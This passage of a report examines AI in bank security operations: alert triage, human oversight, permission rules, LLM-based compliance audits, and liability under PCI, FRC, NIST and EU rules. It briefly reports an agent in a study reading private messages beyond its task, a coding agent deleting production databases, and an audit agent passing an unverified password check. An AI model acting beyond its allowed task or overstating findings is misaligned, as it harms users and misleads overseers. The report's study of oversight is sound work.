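*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a single action may also give a reviewer too little information to judge it. At the bank, closing each of three alerts could look reasonable, even though the alerts together show an intruder moving between machines.

Approving types of action in advance avoids the fatigue, but only if the rules settle the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who decided on each action individually allowed 40% of these unwanted actions. Another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each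 of four kinds of action, and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of them.

The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. The participants were not security staff, and the comparison is not fully random because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately. Still, a bank that wants to protect its payments system should write "never close automatically" rather than "ask an analyst if in doubt".

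Sampling finds few individual attacks, because only about one closed alert in 32,000 is a real attack. It is more useful for finding repeated mistakes, such as closing alerts because a search returned no results. The bank could learn more by selecting riskier closures for review and adding staged attacks, which would also give analysts feedback they don't get from ordinary closures.

People are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they decide before seeing its answer, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the recommendation may lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little. Its design presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending a verdict. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw only the AI's accurate predictions and were otherwise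 told that it deferred to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

The bank could combine these designs by forbidding automatic closure for its most important systems and mixing 100 closed alerts, plus a few staged attacks, into the queue of 127 escalations. Investigating them all without knowing the model's verdicts would take about 38 hours a day, which is enough work for five analysts. This would show whether the analysts can recognise an attack, though it would not catch most of the attacks the model missed.

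### Actions that AI may take alone

The PCI Security Standards Council sets security standards for organisations that handle payment card data. Under its guidance on AI, an AI system should not perform operations that require someone to formally accept responsibility, such as giving management approval or acting as custodian of encryption keys. The system may contribute to an approval decision and carry it out afterwards. People should be able to trace its actions in logs, and one named person should be responsible for them.

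This does not require a person to approve every action. In PCI SSC's example of installing software patches, a responsible person may approve the whole activity or each system separately, depending on a risk analysis. By the same reasoning, a named manager at the bank could approve automatic closure for certain types of alert. The risk, as in the guidance's worst case for AI that summarises logs, is that the system keeps reporting that everything is fine when some areas need attention.

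PCI SSC gives AI systems more freedom to take fail-secure actions, which restrict access when something may be wrong. During an attack, an AI system may isolate a machine or slow down network traffic without waiting for approval, because speed matters and a mistaken isolation soon becomes apparent. Closing an alert does the opposite, because it leaves any attacker's access in place.

Fail-secure actions can still do serious damage. In the earlier trial by Banstola and colleagues, the assistant recommended isolating a web server because of a supposed database attack. An analyst told it to check the traffic, which was a request for an image with "Reverse" in its file name. If the bank's model isolated a machine with every escalation, it would disconnect about 12 harmless machines for each one under attack. This would be worthwhile only if isolating an attacked machine immediately, without waiting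 for an analyst, prevented more than 12 times the harm caused by a wrongful isolation.

That may be true of an office laptop that someone can reconnect in minutes. It is much less likely to be true of a payment server, where a wrongful isolation could stop customers' card payments. PCI SSC also warns that such powers could make denial-of-service attacks easier, because an attacker may only need to make the server look compromised for the bank's own model to take it offline. The bank could let the model isolate laptops by itself and require an on-call engineer's approval for payment servers, if the engineer can look at the traffic as well as the model's summary of it.

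## Can a language model judge whether security rules are met?

A rule that an engineer must approve the isolation of a payment server protects the bank only if the bank's systems enforce it. A compliance assessment checks whether they do. The bank can assess its own controls, which are the measures it takes to reduce risks, and outside assessors do the same when the bank has to show others that it meets a standard. A language model can do part of the work in either case. As in alert triage, its most dangerous mistakes are the lenient ones, which here means judging that a rule is met when it is not.

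### From a requirement to a finding

Suppose the bank requires employees to change their passwords at least every 90 days. An assessor would get from this rule to a finding in five steps:

1. Make the rule testable. The assessor decides which accounts it covers, whether accounts used by programs are exempt, and on which date to measure.
2. Check that a control exists, by reading the policy and looking at the password settings.
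3. Collect evidence that the control operates, such as the date on which each employee last changed their password.
4. Run the test, which here means calculating each password's age and comparing it with 90 days.
5. Conclude that the bank meets the requirement, does not meet it, or has provided too little evidence, and record the evidence behind the conclusion.

A policy can exist on paper while nobody follows it, so it matters which kind of evidence the assessor has.

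| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The bank has adopted a 90-day rule | Nobody may have configured the systems to enforce it |
| Password settings | The system enforces a 90-day limit today | An administrator may have exempted some accounts |
| Date of each last change | Which passwords are too old today | A password changed yesterday may have been three years old until then |
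| Change records for the whole year | Whether employees followed the rule all year | The records may leave out some systems |

A model that reads only the policy document can establish only that the bank has a rule. It can still save time, because policies are long and rarely use the same words as the standard. The bank's policy might call the rule "credential rotation" and list the exemptions in another document, and a model could find both passages and match them to the requirement. Ordinary software should calculate the password ages. It can do this for every account, so the assessor would not need a sample.

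### What an agent concluded about two passwords

Chin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Security Audit Using Large Language Model based Agent*, tested an agent on almost exactly this rule. They gave GPT-4 access to the Windows command line and a guide to password settings from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security recommendations. The agent answered six questions, two of which asked whether the users Penny and Patrick had changed their passwords in the past 90 days. Two more asked whether the machine's settings complied with the guide, once before and once after the researchers applied a password policy. The last two asked whether each user's account complied. The researchers marked all six answers "Pass".

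At least one of those passes is doubtful. The agent ran the right command and learned that Patrick's password dated from 17 November 2024. It noticed that it did not know the current date but did not look it up. It answered that Patrick complied "if today's date is after 17/11/2024 and within 90 days of it", which only restates the rule. The password was acceptable until 15 February 2025. On 1 March, the right finding would have been that the password was 104 days old and the account did not meet the requirement. Without a date, the agent should have concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

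The agent concluded that Penny had failed the password-age check because she had last changed her password in 2019. This was correct, but Chin and colleagues suspect that the agent guessed the current date from its training data. Such a guess could lead to the wrong verdict when a password is close to the age limit.

Even if all six passes were correct, they would be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. A tool that fails 39% of the time would pass six independent tests about one time in 20. The agent also could not run some Windows commands, which occasionally caused false positives or an endless loop. Chin and colleagues describe the agent as much faster than a manual audit, but they report no timings for either.

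GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would be more likely to look up the date. The people who graded Patrick's answer made the other mistake when they accepted a condition as a finding, so a better model would not correct it. A bank should decide what a complete answer has to contain before it tests such a tool.

### Judging documents and promises

Most newer tests cover only the reading part of the work. For *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) collected three real sets of security policies. Certified auditors had already judged each set against the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. The auditors found that the policies covered the control in 169 of the 279 cases and did not in the other 110. The researchers put the same questions to eight small models that run on an ordinary computer, so the organisation's policies never have to leave its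 premises. For each control, software picked out the five most relevant passages, and the model had to answer "conformity" or "non-conformity", with no option to report insufficient evidence.

The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of covered controls a model recognises and the share of gaps it finds, and guessing would give 50%. The published scores and the auditors' totals together imply that the model passed about 42% of the gaps as compliant and wrongly failed about 8% of the covered controls. A smaller version of Granite came second, with 73.4%. It passed only about 27% of the gaps but wrongly failed about 26% of the covered controls. A bank that most fears an undetected gap would do better with the smaller model, provided it has the staff to check the extra false alarms.

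These rates are uncertain because the evidence comes from only three organisations. The study's 26,784 answers are repeated attempts at the same 279 questions, using different models and ways of selecting passages.

Some of the errors arose because the prompt contained both the ISO requirement and passages from the policy, and many models confused the two. One reported that a policy covered data masking (hiding sensitive values) when only the requirement mentioned it. The bank could catch such mistakes by making the model quote the passage it relies on and having ordinary software check that the quotation appears in the policy. The models' stated confidence would help less. In the examples that Negi and colleagues analysed, it was 90 or 95 for "conformity" and 30 for "non-conformity", so it mostly repeated the verdict.

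Negi and colleagues state that they judged only whether the documents cover a control, not whether anyone has implemented it. Even a perfect score on this test would therefore not show that any control works.

A supplier's description of its own security is also weak evidence. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, wrote a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its controls. They asked five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 50 professionals to rate the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals averaged 3.60. The 32 senior and specialist participants averaged 3.87. In one answer, the supplier said that it had antimalware software on every device and tested it quarterly. The professionals rated this at 3.5 on average, while the models' ratings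 ranged from 0.8 to 2.3.

The supplier does not exist, so nobody can check which ratings were right or confirm Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that the models underestimate risk. The professionals also disagreed widely, and only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. The models may have rated the risk lower because experienced people discount what suppliers claim about themselves, while the models accepted more of those claims. If so, the bank could ask the model to list which answers have supporting evidence instead of asking it for a rating.

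Researchers have tested models on similar tasks in other areas. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compares models' judgments with those of legal experts on whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act, using sample documents that a language model helped generate. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) describes cooperating agents that worked through a case study for IT-Grundschutz, the security method of Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Fixed software checks helped limit fabricated content, but the paper concludes that full automation "remains elusive".

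### From single findings to an overall score

If a control is itself text, such as program code, a model can read the control as well as the policy. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos (2026) tested five models on 42 Java functions, which are small units of a program. The models judged whether each function followed, did not follow, or did not need each of 16 practices for checking input from outside, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Experts had labelled all 672 combinations of function and practice by hand.

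The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers, for the strongest model and a smaller one.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The practice and the function | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Also related weaknesses and examples of bad code | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Also the code of other functions it calls | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Explicit criteria for "followed" and "not followed" | 0.90 | 0.74 |

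Both models did worse when they were also given the code of other functions, even though one function often relies on another to do the checking. Yarotskyi and colleagues attribute this to the amount of irrelevant code, so an assessor should probably select evidence for each requirement instead of giving the model everything.

Explicit criteria helped the smaller model most, but for some practices part of the gain came from narrowing what the models had to judge. Several practices depend on how an application encodes text, which Java programs usually configure outside the function being checked. Under the new criteria, the models considered only the code inside the function. GPT-4.1-mini's score on one of these practices rose from about 0.46 to 1.00. The model could now answer reliably, but a pass no longer showed that the application as a whole followed the practice.

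Some models also noticed that a function checked its input but missed that the function continued even when the input failed the check. Such a check is like a password policy that isn't enforced.

The researchers then wanted one score per function, from 0 to 1. When they asked the models for it directly, the scores were off by 0.40 to 0.60 on average and varied between equivalent inputs. The alternative was to let the models judge only the single practices and combine their findings with a fixed formula:

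score = 1 ÷ (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + … + wₙ/rₙ)

Here r is the result for each applicable practice, 1 if the code follows it and 0 if not. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for practices that prevent common weaknesses. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so one bad result lowers the score sharply. For example, if two equally important practices had results of 1 and 0.1, their ordinary average would be 0.55, but the formula gives 0.18. If any result approaches 0, the whole score does too. The study reports many scores between 0 and 1, so its software must penalize missing practices a little less than the printed formula does.

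With explicit criteria and this formula, the scores clearly separated secure functions from deliberately vulnerable versions. However, the comparison with the direct scores is less fair than it looks, because the "correct" scores came from applying the same formula to the experts' labels. Models that gave direct scores therefore had to match a formula they had not been shown. The formula is also harsh. Even secure functions typically scored below 0.40, so a model that gave one 0.9 would have counted as badly wrong, although many people would agree with that score.

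A formula is useful because it always gives the same score for the same findings, and anyone can trace a low score to the practice that caused it. But it cannot correct a wrong finding. GPT-3.5 Turbo credited one function with practices the function did not follow, so the formula gave it an inflated score.

A formula also misses weaknesses that appear in none of the single findings. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, gives an example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). An AI tool compares controls with the criteria one by one and combines the results. It may overstate how well the controls work together because nobody asked it to look for shared weaknesses. At the bank, the password rule, the access approvals and the log reviews might each pass even though a single administrator could switch off all three.

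### Three ways to reach a wrong conclusion

The FRC classes this example as deficient output, meaning that the tool's answer is wrong or incomplete. It also warns that, even when the answer is right, people may misuse it because they misunderstand what it means, or the firm's methodology may fail the auditing standard although everyone follows it correctly.

The FRC wrote its guidance for audits of company accounts. The table below extends it to security compliance by applying the three risks to the password rule.

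| Risk | How it could affect the password rule | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The model passes an account without knowing the current date | Have software supply the date and calculate each password's age |
| Misuse of output | The model correctly reports that the policy contains a 90-day rule, and the assessor writes that employees change their passwords | Label every finding as "documented" or "observed" |
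| Non-compliant methodology | The procedure accepts today's password ages, although the standard asks whether the control worked all year | Compare the procedure with the standard before anyone uses the tool |

Testing the model more thoroughly helps only with deficient output. Even if an evaluation found that the model reads policies without error, the bank could still reach a false conclusion about its passwords.

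The FRC leaves firms considerable freedom in how they control these risks. In one of its two worked examples, a model summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the full minutes. In the other, a model searches contracts for terms that make errors in reported revenue more likely. Ordinary software turns the model's findings into a risk score, and auditors examine every contract above a threshold. Nobody checks the model's judgement contract by contract, so the firm has to rely much more on how the tool performed in testing before approval. The FRC calls this approval "certification", though no outside body is involved.

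The bank could use a model in the same way to choose which access approvals an assessor should examine. The model could read all of them, whereas a person might have time for only a few dozen. But the FRC points out that this procedure may be less conclusive about each item than a traditional check, and the methodology must not overstate what the procedure shows.

### Who may make the finding

Outside assessors of payment card security have less freedom to use AI. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), a qualified person has to make the final decision on whether each requirement is met. An AI system should not interpret complex requirements, carry out inspections or authorise the release of a report. It may review documents, settings and logs, draft working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for the report.

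Under the guidelines, the assessor should obtain the client's consent before using AI on its data and explain which tasks the AI will perform. The assessor's firm should test the tool against known benchmarks, compare its results with manual assessments and use it only for types of evidence on which it has been tested. A qualified person who did not develop the tool should check its accuracy. The guidelines don't set a maximum error rate, so two firms could follow them with tools of very different quality. If an AI system's output is faulty, the lead assessor and the firm bear the consequences.

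Under one provision, if the bank uses its own AI tool to monitor its card systems, the outside assessor cannot rely on that tool's assessment of the evidence. The assessor still has to do all of their own tests, including taking independent samples, examining systems and interviewing staff. The tool may help the bank find and fix gaps before the assessment.

The PCI Security Standards Council also expects people to review and approve everything the AI produces, while the FRC's example does not require them to do this for each contract. The difference is smaller than it appears, because the model in that example only selects what auditors will test, and the auditors still draw the conclusion. Even when review is mandatory, reviewers may defer too readily to the AI (automation bias), especially if an assessor has 93 drafted findings to approve in an afternoon.

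A model can also end up judging whether security rules are met without anyone calling it an assessor. Some companies have agents audit new software before release, and can accept or block the code based on the findings. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) treats such an agent as a security control that needs its own assessment. Approval of an ordinary scanning tool lasts until someone changes its program, rules or surroundings, but approval of an agent is less dependable because the provider can replace the underlying model without changing the model's name.

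### NIST's draft guide

NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) covers using AI to prepare an assessment, not to decide its result. The CSF, or Cybersecurity Framework, is NIST's list of security outcomes that organisations use to plan and describe their defences. NIST released the guide as a draft on 19 August and accepted comments until 15 October, according to NIST's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Analysis and Reporting*.

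The draft guide contains sample prompts for three tasks: reviewing an organisation's security policies and strategy, describing its current security, and describing the security it wants to achieve. The prompts for the two descriptions tell the model to use only the attached documents, cite them, and state plainly when the documents do not address an outcome. NIST expects AI could cut the time for a first draft from weeks to hours, but it gives no measurements. NIST also states that the examples "are not prescriptive assessment or assurance methodologies", so the bank could not cite the guide as proof that a model's output is a valid assessment.

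The prompt for describing current security has the model fill in separate columns for policies and practices, then list every practice entry based on a documented process instead of observed behaviour. These are useful steps for any compliance tool. But the exercise files for the guide's fictional Halverston Community Bank consist of requirements, interview notes, a policy handbook, a list of risks and a template. They include no system settings or logs, so the model can at best report what employees say they do.

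NIST wants qualified staff to review the output before anyone bases a decision on it, and suggests comparing the results of several AI tools. Comparing them can expose something one model made up, but it is less useful when the models share a tendency, such as giving low ratings. All five models in the study by Pinto and colleagues gave lower average ratings than the professionals, so their agreement would have made the low ratings look more reliable. Someone would have to inspect a real supplier's systems to find out whether the ratings were too low.

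## Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

The rules for payment card assessments specify who bears the consequences of a faulty AI output, but no such simple rule covers a bank whose model closes an alert about a real attack. The person responsible could be the one who caused the mistake, had a duty to prevent it, must explain it or pays for the damage, and these may be different people.

### One missed attack

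In this invented case, a developer trains the model and a security vendor builds the bank's triage product around it. An intruder probes one of the bank's web servers. The model searches for other records of the exact web path in the alert, finds none and closes the alert. The bank has each analyst check 400 closures per shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The analyst who checks this one sees the empty search result and confirms the closure. Two weeks later, the intruder reaches the payments system and steals €3 million.

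Investigators then learn that the vendor had switched to a new version of the model a month before the attack. In the vendor's tests, the new version was better overall but closed more alerts after searches that found nothing.

| Party | What it knew | What it could control | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The new version's general test results, but nothing about the bank | Training and the release of new versions | To the vendor: a working service, but no level of accuracy |
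| Security vendor | The new version's weakness with empty searches | Instructions, search tools and choice of version | To the bank: 30 days' notice of a new version, but no maximum miss rate |
| Bank | The old version's miss rate | The contract, staffing and where to use the model | To its customers: secure accounts |
| Approving manager | The test report on the old version | Which types of alert the model may close | To the bank: a fresh review after any change |
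| Analyst | The alert and one empty search | One verdict, for 72 seconds | To the bank: to follow the review procedure |

The vendor broke a clear duty by switching versions without notice. The manager would have had to review the approval but never heard about the change. The bank also failed in its duty by setting the number of closures to check at 400 a shift, which is more than anyone can check properly. The manager is the natural person to explain why the model could close web alerts at all, but the bank will probably pay for most of the loss.

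Establishing what caused the mistake is harder. The investigators can replay the alert many times with each version, and if the old one nearly always escalates it, the switch made the difference. Even then, the new version might have done well with different instructions. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, compare such systems to a blended soup, where it may be impossible to tell which ingredient tastes wrong and the problem may be the combination. Each company also sees only the parts it manages, so the bank would need the vendor's help to replay the alert.

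### The nearest person takes the blame

The bank's records show only one human decision on this alert, the analyst's. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how a person in this position can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

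One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

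Elish objects to treating the operators' mistakes as the whole explanation. The bank's analyst also made a mistake, one that was easy to make in 72 seconds. Firing the analyst would not fix the new version, make the vendor give notice, or reduce the 400 closures per shift.

Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. Records that name only the human reviewer, like those of Microsoft's access review agent, probably make it more likely.

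### When nobody answers

The bank could also end up with nobody to blame, because everyone involved has an excuse that is at least partly true. The developer never promised accuracy. The vendor can argue that its customers choose what to automate. The bank bought a product that had passed its tests, nobody told the manager about the new version, and the analyst followed the procedure.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, propose a way to prevent this, based on a review of 122 studies. They define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it against a standard and impose consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough if nobody can act on it. Their framework, which they published in August 2026, has four layers, each with parties that must answer for it:

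1. The model developer answers for the model's identity, training and documentation.
2. The application developer and the deployer answer for the instructions, search tools and filters around the model.
3. The deployer and the professional who reviews the output answer for human oversight.
4. The deployer, as a company, answers for assigning roles, investigating incidents and putting things right for the people affected.

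The bank can give orders to its manager and analysts, but not to the model developer. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, accountability most often fails between the deployer and the developer, where the deployer can only choose another model, negotiate contract terms or rely on regulation. The bank's position is even weaker because its contract is with the vendor, not the developer.

The framework has not been tried in practice. It also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, the step the bank wants to remove. For agents, Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest authorising actions in advance, limiting their number, and making it possible to interrupt and reverse them. The bank can easily reopen a closed alert, but the intruder will already have had two weeks inside its systems.

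### Is one named person enough?

A common remedy is to make one named person responsible, as the PCI Security Standards Council recommends for AI systems. This solves the problem of excuses, because customers, auditors and the bank's board all know whom to ask. Whether it creates a moral crumple zone depends on who that person is. The analyst would be the worst choice. The manager would be better, because the manager can stop automatic closure. But the manager can't hire more analysts or force the vendor to announce a new version, so holding the manager responsible for the whole outcome would just make the manager the crumple zone instead.

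The rule works for explaining a decision if the named person had the authority, information and time to make it. It is a poor way to decide who caused a loss or who should pay. Chaturvedi and colleagues want a named person behind each override, configuration change and approval, which suits the bank better than naming one person for everything. Problems can still arise between those decisions, so the bank also needs an executive who controls both the budget and the vendor's contract.

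### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

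The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer would have helped. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

A triage model gives customers no information, so a customer of the bank would need a different claim, such as that the bank was careless in protecting accounts. The bank's tests and staffing would then be evidence of how careful it had been. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm from AI agents. Triage raises this problem because a bank that took every reasonable precaution might still miss about 3% of attacks, and customers harmed by those misses could not show that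 it had been careless.

Google's AI search summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable. It rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A security vendor could try a similar defence by pointing to a clause that tells customers to review every verdict. But the ruling is about statements to the public, so it does not settle how a court would treat a contract between two companies.

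Neither case involved an agent that acts on its own. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still described liability for harm to consumers from such agents as a wide-open question.

### EU product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

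The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Several of its rules would help the victim of a missed attack:

- If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court must take into account that it failed to do so. A triage model is arguably such a product.
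- Warnings do not make a defective product safe.
- Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from later updates under their control.
- An intruder's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.
- If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect is likely.
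- The maker of a defective component, such as the model, can be liable alongside the maker of the product.
- No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the victim.

However, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. Most losses from a missed attack are therefore not covered.

| Loss after the missed attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The bank loses €3 million | No, because the bank is a company |
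| A customer loses savings | No, if the loss is purely financial |
| The intruder publishes a customer's account details | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| The intruder destroys the only copy of private documents that a customer stored with the bank | Possibly |
| A customer develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly |

In the last two cases, the victim would still have to show that a defect caused the damage, with the help of the presumptions where they apply. The bank could also be the defendant. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so can one that substantially modifies a product before putting it into service. A bank might count as a manufacturer through modification if it bought a tool designed only to advise analysts and reconfigured it to close alerts.

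The AI Liability Directive would have been more relevant to the bank, because it would have helped companies as well as individuals prove fault in claims about AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, arguing that AI companies should pay for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act does not fully cover the bank's situation, because it regulates how companies develop and use AI, not who compensates them for a loss.

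### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The bank's claim against the vendor therefore depends mainly on their contract. A vendor can disclaim any guarantee that its product will detect attacks. It can also make the customer responsible for reviewing every verdict, which makes little sense for a product sold to close alerts without review. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes even when it breaks a promise. Software contracts often set the cap at one year's fees.

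Suppose the bank pays the vendor €1 million a year and the cap is the same amount. Under the earlier assumptions, missed attacks would cost the bank about €22 million a year. The cap would cover less than 5% of that, even if the vendor were liable for every miss.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase similarly warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses.

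Insurance may pay for part of the remaining loss. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies (the latter cover professional mistakes). Most insurers' policies do not address AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims.

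The bank's case shows why the wording of an exclusion matters. A criminal stole the money, a loss that cyber insurance would normally cover, but an AI system had closed the alert. An exclusion for losses caused by AI might not apply, while an exclusion for any loss connected with the use of AI probably would. Other cases involve no intruder. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) discusses a coding agent that deleted a software company's production databases in April 2026.

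The table shows who would bear the €3 million loss under different terms. It assumes the bank can prove that any broken promise led to the loss.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor kept its promises, and the bank's policy excludes AI | €0 | €0 | €3 million |
| The vendor gave no notice of the new version, and the bank's policy excludes AI | €1 million | €0 | €2 million |
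| The vendor kept its promises, and the bank's policy covers losses above €250,000 | €0 | €2.75 million | €250,000 |

The vendor's own insurance matters too. If it excludes AI, a small vendor might be unable to pay even the €1 million.

### Matching duties to control

The bank may have little power to change these terms, but it can avoid giving people duties they cannot fulfil. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a model, although the code is for developers of general-purpose AI, not banks. It separates four responsibilities: owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the bank separated them in the same way, the manager who approves automatic closure would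 not be the only one judging whether it works.

| Who | Duty | Authority and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | Test each new version and give the bank 30 days' notice | Chooses the version, but keeps the old one running until the bank agrees to switch |
| Responsible executive | Oversee the risk and arrange staffing, contracts and insurance | Controls the budget |
| Approving manager | Decide which types of alert the model may close, and explain that decision | Can suspend automatic closure at once |
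| Monitoring team | Run staged attacks and investigate samples of closed alerts | Has access to every closed alert and reports to the executive |
| Internal auditors | Check that the others fulfil their duties | Can see contracts, test results and records |
| Analyst | Investigate assigned alerts carefully | Has ten minutes per alert and all the logs, and can reopen any alert |

The executive cannot shift all responsibility to the vendor, because the EU's cybersecurity and financial resilience laws, NIS2 and DORA, also place duties on the bank's management. The bank could negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability for failing to announce a new version, which would give the vendor a stronger reason to announce it. Analysts would check at most 48 alerts per shift instead of 400, so it would be fairer to hold them accountable for a careless verdict.

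Some attacks will get through even if everyone does their job. The manager's written approval should state how many attacks the bank expects to miss each year, and the executive should also sign it, because the bank will have to pay for most of them.

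## What do laws require before and during use?

Before the manager and the executive sign that approval, the bank needs to know which laws apply to the model. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, and a model that only sorts a bank's security alerts almost certainly isn't one. Laws on financial resilience and data protection apply however the AI Act classifies the model, and for now they matter more to the bank. None of the laws discussed here sets a maximum miss rate.

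### How the AI Act classifies a system

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the first is to be a safety component of a product such as a lift or medical device, or to be such a product itself, if an outside body must assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, biometrics and law enforcement.

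Classification under Annex III depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. Human review doesn't change this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by telling customers to have an analyst confirm every verdict. It also can't split a system into cooperating agents and classify each one separately if together they serve a listed purpose.

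The Act is binding, while the guidelines only give the European Commission's interpretation of it. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed them as a draft after the Act changed in July.

### Alert triage

Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, which means digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects people or the physical infrastructure from harm. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components that serve only cybersecurity (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission's examples of excluded systems include decoys that lure attackers and tools that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses.

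The bank's model is also outside this category because banking is not on the list of infrastructure. Even in the listed sectors, the Commission would count only systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical.

The exclusion depends on the word "solely". Suppose a power company lets its triage agent shut down a turbine when the logs show signs of tampering. The agent would protect equipment and people from physical harm, and the Commission's list of safety functions includes triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions. The company could probably no longer rely on the cybersecurity exclusion.

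Despite the exclusion, the Commission's guidance on products names cybersecurity systems as potentially covered, according to a lawyers' note in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). For example, an AI system that guards a connected insulin pump against tampering might qualify, because a failure could injure the patient. In July 2026, the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, but the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualify.

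The law-enforcement category covers certain tools for the police and for organisations acting on their behalf, such as those that evaluate how reliable evidence is. A bank that uses an AI product to investigate an attack on itself is not acting for the police. But if a vendor sold the same product to a cybercrime unit for judging whether server logs are reliable evidence, that use could be high-risk.

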